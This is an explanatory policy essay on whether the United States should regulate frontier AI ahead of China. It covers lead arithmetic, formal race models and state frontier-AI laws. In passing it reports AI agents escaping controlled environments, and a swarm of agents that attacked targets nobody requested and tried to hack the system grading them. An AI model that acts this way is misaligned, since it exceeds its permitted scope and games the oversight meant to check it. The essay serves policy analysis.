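# Should the United States regulate AI first? The disagreements that decide the question

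## The question and the disagreements behind it

Most of the companies that train frontier models, the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, are American. Many researchers, including some at those companies, think that such models could carry out large cyberattacks on their own, escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. Governments can respond with rules for these companies, known as frontier developers. A rule might require them to report accidents, submit a model for testing, wait for approval or stop. In the United States, the debate over such rules nearly always turns to China, which has capable developers outside Congress's authority.

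The objection is that a rule which slows American developers but not Chinese ones shrinks the American lead, and that if it slows them enough, the most capable models in the world will come from companies the rule doesn't cover. The worry predates today's models. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that regulation might slow American industry so that "China or somebody else" made faster progress. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023) quotes both remarks to rebut them. Altman was asking for regulation that spring, so the objection isn't raised only by people who want no rules.

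In this debate, leading means binding a country's own developers before other countries bind theirs. The United States would not be the first to regulate AI in general. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and since January 2023 China has required providers of generative AI services to "dispel rumors" spread by their products. The objection is to a narrower set of rules, those that address catastrophic risks from frontier models and slow developers down.

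The lead, L, is the number of months a rival country needs to match the best American model. The effective delay, d, is how much later American developers reach a given capability because of a rule. It can be far shorter than the delay written into the rule, since a company that must hold back a finished model for three months can spend those months training the next one. If the same rule delays China by r, the lead after the rule is L − d + r. With invented figures, a six-month lead, an effective delay of two months and a one-month delay in China would leave a lead of five months. Differential slowing means slowing one country's progress more than another's, and here it is the difference between d and r. The objection is strong when that difference is large relative to L and losing the lead would be bad.

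### The cruxes as a tree

Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, broke those two conditions into smaller questions. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher on AI governance, calls them cruxes: questions on which a person's overall view depends, so that a different answer would change the view. He wrote the post quickly and asked for corrections, but it is still a good map. In plain words:

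- How much would the rule slow the United States relative to other countries?
  - How much would it slow American developers at all, given what they already do unprompted?
  - Would China adopt the same rule, or could Washington enforce it abroad?
  - How much does Chinese progress feed on American progress?
- How bad would that be?
  - Directly: How far behind is China, and how fast could it catch up? How much safer are American developers than Chinese ones? Is it safer to have few developers at the frontier, in few countries? How much worse would Chinese control of powerful AI be? Could an American company escape the rule by moving?
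  - Indirectly: Would Washington drop the rule once the lead shrank? Would the lead be better spent on a later rule? Would a smaller lead make it harder for the leading developers to coordinate? Would the rule make China more or less willing to sign an agreement?

"China" often stands for any foreign state here. On the question of moving, Stein-Perlman reminds readers that it includes Canada.

On relative slowing, a rule that only writes down what the leading companies already do delays them almost not at all, but Stein-Perlman notes that it does not add much safety either. He sees some minor benefits, in that it makes less cautious companies safer, keeps careful ones from becoming less careful, and may make later regulation more productive. His impression was that China was "very unlikely" to follow an American rule voluntarily. The remaining possibility is extraterritorial reach, the power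 of a country's rules to bind conduct outside its borders, but he did not claim to know how far it would extend.

The size of r depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress. American advances can reach China through published research, leaks, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs to pass on some of its ability. Toner, Xiao and Ding compared Chinese developers to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. If that is right, slowing the American frontier also slows China, and the lead shrinks by less than the effective delay. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post went further and expected China to steal whatever American companies built. In that case, the lead is worth less than it looks, and security matters more than speed.

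How long China needs to catch up depends heavily on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialized chips. Export controls, which are government limits on selling or giving access to listed goods and technology abroad, can restrict China's supply. Their effect depends on enforcement, smuggling and whether Chinese companies can rent American chips through the cloud. Another question is how harmful a Chinese lead would be. Stein-Perlman had the impression that leading American developers were a lot safer than leading Chinese ones. Chinese control of powerful AI also seemed to him moderately worse than American control, but he thought this mattered less than the difference in safety.

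The indirect effects are easier to overlook. If a weak rule uses up months of the lead today, those months won't be available for a stronger rule when the models are more dangerous. A lead may also help in bargaining. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States and China would set up some protocol for AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). Bessent was describing talks between governments, whereas Stein-Perlman had coordination between developers in mind, and an official's account of his own negotiating position is weak evidence. Still, if Bessent is right, a rule that uses up the lead also reduces the chance of a joint rule.

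In 2023, Stein-Perlman guessed that the government should avoid slowing the leading companies much. He said he would change his mind if he learned that foreign developers were further behind than he believed, or that the leading companies' safety advantage over the rest was smaller than he believed. He thought it particularly important to know how far American rules would reach abroad and whether companies could really move, and he hoped readers could answer both questions.

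He asks whether strong regulation would come later if it did not come now, but his tree includes little or nothing on whether Washington is likely to pass a binding rule at all. A case for regulating first has no practical use if Congress cannot pass the law or the president vetoes it. The choice is then between state laws, executive orders and company promises, each of which affects the lead differently. The odds of passage also matter to anyone who would rather wait, because a lead preserved to make room for a later law is wasted if that law never passes.

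### Which rules the objection touches

The China objection applies only to rules that slow American progress toward powerful systems. Stein-Perlman's example is strong regulation of large training runs. A current example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before such systems were deployed. During the pause, d would grow by almost a month every month.

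Other rules barely slow AI development. Stein-Perlman lists incident reporting and clearer liability for harms. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Writing the report takes some staff time, but developers don't have to pause training to do it.

Some rules slow rivals, so r exceeds d and the lead grows. Stein-Perlman includes export controls, security standards, and limits on publishing research or sharing model weights (the parameters of a trained model) in this group. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, a push from both parties to write stricter controls on chip exports into the year-end defense bill.

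Real laws combine these effects. SB 53 also makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, which is a security rule. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct American policy toward export controls and international agreements as well as a pause. Rules of the same kind can also have different effects. An audit requirement could add a week of paperwork or delay a release by a quarter, depending on who must sign what and when. So "Should the United States regulate first?" has no single answer, and someone who worries about losing the American lead can consistently oppose a pause and support most other rules.

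### Who holds what

David Sacks, an AI investor who was President Trump's AI czar and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, makes the objection most bluntly. In July 2026, a day after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong model called Kimi K3, he complained that America was holding itself back with bans on new data centers and proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, adding that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down." Kimi K3 is good evidence about the size of the American lead but weak evidence that regulation had shrunk it, since no American statute required approval of frontier models when Moonshot trained Kimi K3. Sacks's case is a forecast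 about rules that did not yet exist. He also favors addressing risks "in a targeted way," which leaves room for him to support some regulation.

Trump takes the same side. He posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in September 2026 and told the United Nations the next day that the United States would encourage the technology, "not rein it in," according to Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that he also rejected international control of AI outright in that speech and had vowed days earlier not to allow the industry's "destruction." His record is less absolute than his speeches, since in June he signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar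 Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

The early reply came from Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding in 2023. They agreed that it would be bad to cripple American companies while Chinese ones flourished, but denied that this was about to happen. Chinese researchers had told them that China's large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) were at least two or three years behind. Chinese developers also relied on foreign research and hardware. Among the Chinese models they studied, 17 used chips from America's Nvidia and three used Chinese-made ones. China's own rules were also heavier than anything under discussion in Washington. A draft from April 2023 would have made developers verify the accuracy of their training data, a serious burden for developers who scrape text from the web. They also recalled the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War,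 supposed Soviet advantages that shaped American policy and turned out to be fictional.

The estimate of a two- or three-year lead has held up worst, since Chinese models now trail by months. Anyone who based the reply on that number alone needs to reconsider it. The points about borrowed research, scarce chips and Chinese censorship are separate claims that can be true even when the lead is short.

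A conditional position from the same period is that the United States should slow down, but only as far as its lead allows. In 2023 *Regulate or Compete*, an essay from the AI governance newsletter Navigating AI Risks, reduced the question to two variables, how desirable regulation is and whether the United States is on course to keep its lead. It concluded that both the lead and the risks were large enough to justify guardrails "even if it stifles innovation." Because this argument depends on the lead, it weakens if the lead shrinks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is now the best-known advocate of pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the government should have standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

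Sanders and Casar would stop without waiting for China. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could destroy or disempower humanity. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors' announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, calls a "corporate death penalty." This camp answers the second half of Stein-Perlman's tree differently. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill in a personal capacity, thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is an existential catastrophe. If he is right, a country gains little by building superintelligence first. Someone who shares his fear can still worry that if one country halts, the catastrophe will just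 start in another, which the bill's provisions on treaties and export controls are meant to address.

Advocates of a light touch are close to Sacks, but they accept some law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees divided government as a chance for modest regulation that meets core concerns without giving up innovation. Elsewhere Londono explains that a light touch means avoiding rigid rules that could stifle the technology before anyone understands its benefits, rather than doing nothing. Just before Trump's second term, Brookings' *The global AI race* had advised against new AI laws except where risks were clear and urgent, and otherwise relied on existing statutes and industry cooperation. Its position rested partly on the claims that progress was showing signs of slowing and that most AI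 would probably remain unable to form complex goals of its own. Neither claim has held up well. By September 2026, ten House members from both parties were citing cases of AI agents that had escaped controlled environments.

Some conservatives also dissent about what the race is. Dorsey (2025), in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, published by the Heritage Foundation, argues that the winner will be the country whose people use AI. In her view, safeguards that build trust help America compete, because it has to persuade its citizens to adopt AI, while China can order its citizens to do so. She cites survey results in which 83 percent of people in China see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, against 39 percent in the United States. In another survey she cites, 81 percent of respondents say that laws on responsible use would make them more willing to trust AI. Survey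 answers may not match what people do, and her examples, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm, have little to do with catastrophic risk. But if she is right that adoption decides the race, protecting a lead measured in months of capability is the wrong goal.

### The law in December 2026

No federal statute regulates frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted fewer than 30 of the hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, nearly half of them as parts of spending or defense acts, and that none created broad powers to regulate AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states still acting without comprehensive federal legislation as of December 2, 2026.

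Three states have laws on frontier AI models, and the laws follow the same template. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. All three laws target catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

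California's law came first, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework," a document that sets out how it decides when a model is dangerous, what it does about that, how it secures its weights and how it handles risks from using the model internally. With each new model it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, and it must regularly send the state a summary of risks from internal use. If it breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue. New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same core. The differences are in the details:

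| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
| Ownership statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
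| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three states cut the deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois audit is the largest addition. The auditor must be competent in frontier safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

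None of these laws makes a developer wait for the state to approve a model. Illinois does forbid large developers to operate there without a current ownership statement on file, but this only requires them to submit a form and pay a fee. California's legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. By Stein-Perlman's reasoning, then, the laws should cause almost no effective delay and improve safety modestly, mainly by holding companies to promises they could otherwise drop. The penalties are also small. California's maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. And if a model breaks out of a test environment and injures nobody, its developer must generally report it only if the model deceived the developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

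Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because every major developer does business in these states. Whether the laws last depends on preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. The Trump administration has tried to preempt them without Congress, through an executive order in December 2025, a legislative framework in March 2026 and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally would have barred new state requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors now wants a federal minimum standard that leaves stricter state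 laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

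## When the leader of a race can afford to regulate

Whether a country can regulate AI without losing too much to its rivals depends partly on how those rivals respond. Economists and philosophers have studied this question with formal models of technology races. The models leave out most of politics, but they show what the China objection assumes about the lead, the rival and the danger.

### What a lead buys

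*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model that later papers on AI races still build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ. Each then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

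The teams settle in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. If everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ and picks safety level s, the runner-up can draw level only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of s − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, the highest safety level the leader can choose without provoking a challenge. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls by half, the same lead supports a safety level of 0.4.

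In this model, the leader's caution rises in direct proportion to its lead, and rises faster when losing matters less. American politicians often talk as though enmity were close to 1. Lawfare quotes Senator Chuck Schumer's warning that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere." Anyone who believes that should expect a given lead to produce less caution.

The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and µ set at 2, the model's formulas give no risk if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to take risks, while a team that knows neither capability can't tell whether taking risks would help. This complicates regulation, since audits and incident reports could show a team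 where it stands relative to its rival.

The finding that transparency is dangerous depends on each team choosing once, with no chance to respond to what it learns. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment and find that transparency helps. The firms share a risk of disaster whenever the best model exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. If new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The United States and China can respond to each other, so this model is the better guide here. Although it describes firms, Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the two countries.

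### How many developers are at the frontier

Adding competitors usually raises the risk. In the example with µ at 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 0% to 60% when nobody knows any team's capability, and from 42% to 67% when everyone knows every team's capability. Each team is less likely to win, so it gives up less by gambling. But Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for a lot. The winner of a large field is then probably strong, and strong teams don't need to gamble. They recommended encouraging teams to merge.

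A rule that shrinks the American lead brings Chinese developers closer to the frontier, which could add to the competitive pressure on every developer even if an American company still finishes first. But American companies also race each other, and a federal rule could bind the leading ones. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier.

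In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled three companies during a "takeoff" period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gains from finishing early and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. The companies finish in 18 months if they race and in 69 months under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only part of the way, so most of the benefit depends on binding everyone. Gan applies the model to the accord on superintelligence that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, and in the model the companies race as fast as they did before it.

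The 18 months is an assumption, and Gan chose other inputs to fit it. The model supports the claim that a common rule beats a lone promise more strongly than it supports the 51-month estimate of the difference.

### Slowing down when the rival won't

A rule that applies to all American developers still leaves China free to race. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that has reached the safety threshold and slows down until its rival catches up. Slowing is the leader's best choice if the rival then slows too. If the rival races regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing and 0.3448 by continuing to race, relative to its initial profit, so it races for a gain of less than 2%. When the danger is high enough, the leader does better by slowing alone, even against a rival that always races, but only for a short time before speeding up again.

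*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies two states that each either pause or race toward superintelligence. The paper uses expert surveys to put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if a state wins by racing, and it treats the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. In one of its four situations, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

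In the paper's model, a larger lead makes a state much more willing to pause alone. If the loser gets nothing and the more capable side usually wins, a state with no lead will pause alone only if catastrophe is about nine times as bad as a safe win is good. A state with a lead that would give it an 88% chance of winning if neither side paused will pause alone if catastrophe is 1.4 times as bad. Pausing lowers that state's chance of winning to 62%, a substantial loss, but it also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to just under 6%. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a pause makes the leader's own AI completely safe. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

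The lead is a fixed number in these two-state formulas, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) lets it change from month to month. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for knowledge that spreads from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. A leader that halts therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead in months. If u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the halt begins, the lead lasts (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u times its length in months. A six-month lead lasts six months when u is close to zero and 12 months when u is about 4.

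Gan takes the 12-month figure and the six-month lead as assumptions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Working backward from both, Gan concluded that diffusion must supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share, and if it is much smaller, a halted leader has much less time.

Gan also compared domestic rules for the leader when the follower keeps racing. Under the scenario's pessimistic assumptions, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries go at full speed. A 12-month halt by the leader, with safety research continuing, cuts this to 29%. A rule that leaves 5% of computing power for capability research and reserves 25% for safety cuts it to 41%. But a ceiling on monthly risk raises it to 97%, and a rule that lets companies do research only with older models raises it to 87%, although both make the leader's own AI safer. These two rules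 slow the leader mainly near the end, when the models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up at that point. A rule that looks good in a domestic analysis can therefore do harm when there is a foreign rival.

Small changes in the assumptions can overturn such results. The percentages above assume that all danger ends when the first country reaches the most advanced AI. For a two-year pause by both countries, Gan calculates a 7% chance of catastrophe under that assumption, but 79% if the follower's program continues to completion. More fundamentally, the models treat countries or companies as single decision-makers, although, as Roussel and colleagues point out, an American government also has to win elections. None of the models uses data to estimate how far ahead the United States is or how much China copies. They can show which beliefs support which policy, but testing those beliefs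 requires other evidence.

### Counting the cost of a rule

Two formulas summarize the key disagreements. If the rival's delay r is a share q of the leader's effective delay d, the lead lost is d − r, or d × (1 − q). A rule is worth having if its safety benefit is greater than the added chance of losing the lead multiplied by the added harm of losing it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the effective delay is 1.5 months and rivals share 30% of it. The leader then loses 1.05 months, which leaves about six months of a seven-month lead but under two months of a three-month lead. To convert the remaining lead into a chance of losing, suppose also that breakthroughs, thefts and luck shift the final margin at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of four months. The table repeats the calculation for an effective delay of two and a half days.

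| Effective delay | Lead before the rule | Lead after the rule | Chance of losing the lead, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 7 months | 5.95 months | 4.0%, then 6.8% |
| 1.5 months | 3 months | 1.95 months | 22.7%, then 31.3% |
| 2.5 days | 7 months | 6.94 months | 4.0%, then 4.1% |
| 2.5 days | 3 months | 2.94 months | 22.7%, then 23.1% |

Suppose also that a Chinese lead would be as bad as a ten-point rise in the chance of catastrophe. With a three-month lead, the 1.5-month delay adds 8.6 points to the chance of losing, so the rule must cut the chance of catastrophe by almost 0.9 points to be worth having. With the delay of two and a half days, a cut of 0.04 points is enough. The shorter delay therefore reduces the required cut by a factor of about 20. A milder view of China also reduces it, as does a longer lead, though going from a three-month to a seven-month lead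 reduces it only by a factor of three.

Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. People who agree about China can still disagree about a rule that causes such a delay, because some will count it as six weeks and others as a few days.

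Slowing down tends to cause only a short delay because other inputs keep growing. In Gan's model of competing companies, a developer that cuts the share of its computing power used for research from 50% to 25% finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. It has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage, which makes up for part of the cut.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* measures the effect of regulation in computing power instead of months. It starts from a tenfold American advantage and estimates that concrete safety demands would reduce it by perhaps 1% or 2%. If a company lost 2% of its research computing power, the delay under Gan's model would be about three days, so the two approaches give similar results for testing and paperwork. These percentages don't apply to a pause, which removes all computing power from capability research for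 as long as it lasts.

The share of the delay that rivals also suffer is the least certain input. The 1.5-month delay would shorten the lead by 1.5 months if that share were zero, and by nine days if it were 80%. If Chinese developers depend on American advances, as Toner, Xiao and Ding argued, the share is above zero. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes the same case, citing distillation and theft. *America First*, an essay on Substack, proposes measuring the effect by how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. If most of it does, the essay suggests, unilateral action might work nearly as well as a global agreement, though it calls this speculation. In Gan's two-country model, the follower barely slows down during the first weeks of a halt because it still has almost the whole gap to copy from, so a fixed 30% is probably too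 high for a brief delay.

### Amodei's limit

Dario Amodei uses this kind of reasoning to argue for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He gives two reasons why this has changed. First, AI has been speeding up the development of its successors since roughly the summer of 2026. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worries that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

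He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. Democratic governments would also seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, limited to what they can verify.

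Amodei argues that democracies acting alone can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) examines this argument at length, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) also reports that he sees pacing as constrained by the lead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if American legislation slowed the United States "absolutely correct."

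As a rule of thumb, the limit is too strict when rivals share some of the delay. If they share 30% of it, a seven-month lead would cover ten months of effective delay. But the limit is also too loose, because a country that uses up its entire lead has even odds of losing it, so a cautious government would stop well short. The limit is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's hope for an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, which he believes could greatly reduce the danger. If the American lead is only months, democracies can't gain two years on their own without breaking his rule, even under Gan's favorable assumptions about diffusion. They would need a deal with China or a larger lead.

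The limit matters only if losing the lead would be very bad. Amodei says that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing." He adds that if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Anthropic has similarly argued that whoever leads in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it.

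Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated." He asks what China would lead in, since one country could have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and trained engineers. A lead in models becomes military power only if the leading country can build and supply the weapons and its advantage lasts beyond the next release. He also fears that an overwhelming American lead could provoke China to move against Taiwan before the advantage becomes permanent.

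Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's warning that AI may escape human control and his treatment of Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the state. This charge is weaker, since Amodei considers that Chinese developers might lose control. But that half of his argument needs evidence that they would do worse than American developers. The incident that persuaded him to slow down involved an American company's agents, and he says that similar, milder ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The military half needs the intermediate steps that Bauschard asks for. Neither gap shows that a Chinese lead would be harmless, but Amodei's essay can't settle the matter for people who estimate that harm very differently.

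### Spending the lead now or later

Even if the United States has enough of a lead to slow down, it may be better to wait. The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most valuable late in the takeoff, when going too fast is more dangerous and the available models are more useful for safety research. In Gan's baseline scenario, developers at full speed need about 15 months to cover the first half of the range of capabilities and three months to cover the rest, and three-quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. On this view, any lead used up by slowing down at the level of today's models is wasted. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes a compatible recommendation to extend the American lead now, to gain time for managing risks and leverage in negotiations.

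Saving a lead for later works only if the lead holds its value. In Gan's model, China's growing supply of chips erodes that value even when the gap in capability stays the same. A follower that needs 12 months to catch a halted leader today would need 8.6 months after a year in which neither country advanced, and 5.7 after two. Theft could erase the lead faster. The AI Futures Project concedes that if companies protect their models poorly, it might be better to spend more time at lower capability levels, where there is less to steal. A government that saves its whole lead for the end may also face the problem with Gan's risk ceiling, which slows the leader just as the follower catches up.

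Some preparations barely reduce the lead, so they don't have to wait. The AI Futures Project's preferred system would cap each company's risk at a level that independent assessors estimate. This needs competent assessors and a government able to use their work. Training the assessors takes time, but developers can keep working meanwhile. A government that has prepared this way can slow companies down at short notice, whereas one that waits until the models are dangerous may have only crude tools, such as a blanket pause.

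Washington might also drop an early rule once the American lead shrank, which *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* lists as an indirect effect. In the worst case, the rule slows American developers while models are fairly harmless, the lead shrinks, and Congress repeals the rule just before the dangerous models arrive.

If the leader regulates and later repeals the rule, how much it loses depends on what the rule produced. Safety research done during a slowdown stays useful after repeal. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. A rule that only holds back a model has much less lasting benefit.

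A government could also write the conditions for loosening a rule into the rule. The AI Futures Project would relax its risk limit if China accelerated and tighten it if China adopted similar rules. Setting the conditions in advance would make a retreat less chaotic and could help restraint last. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria, both sides go slowly because each knows that the other will race if it cheats. That threat works only if Washington can see what Chinese developers are doing. When the danger is moderate, joint restraint in their model breaks down if new capabilities stay hidden for too long.

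## How large the American lead is

A rule's drawbacks can look small if the American lead is seven months but large if it is three, and both figures are realistic. Since the spring of 2026, published comparisons of Chinese and American models have put the gap at anywhere from five weeks to eight months. The estimates differ mostly because they use different tests and different ways of converting scores into dates.

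### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A single benchmark is a poor guide to the lead, because good models all score near 100% if it is easy and near zero if it is hard. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one scale, usually with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together.

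Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into a single capability score for each model in its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that each benchmark has a difficulty (the capability a model needs to score 50%) and a slope (how steeply scores rise with capability). Epoch finds the difficulties, slopes and capability scores that best predict all the observed results, so it can compare models that took different tests. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

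The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the US Commerce Department, estimates capability from individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then rescales capability so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. CAISI gave China's DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. By that formula, if DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

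The last step is to find when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score, and small choices can change the answer by months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, scores 149.24 in the data Epoch AI used in September. The first American model to score at least that was GPT-5, eight and a half months earlier. But when Epoch AI compares the two countries, it counts scores within one point as equal and measures the lag from the first American model that beats the Chinese model by more than a point. GPT-5 Pro did that in October 2025, by 1.05 points, which makes the lag six and a half months. If GPT-5 Pro had scored a tenth of a point lower, the first model to qualify would have been Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November, and the lag would be just over five months.

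All of these are backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago American models were where Chinese ones are now. The lead as defined earlier, the time a rival needs to match the best American model, is forward-looking. Forecasting it is hard, but for older models it is possible to look up what happened. By Epoch's September scores, Chinese developers took this long to catch up:

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Months |
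|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 7.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7.2 |
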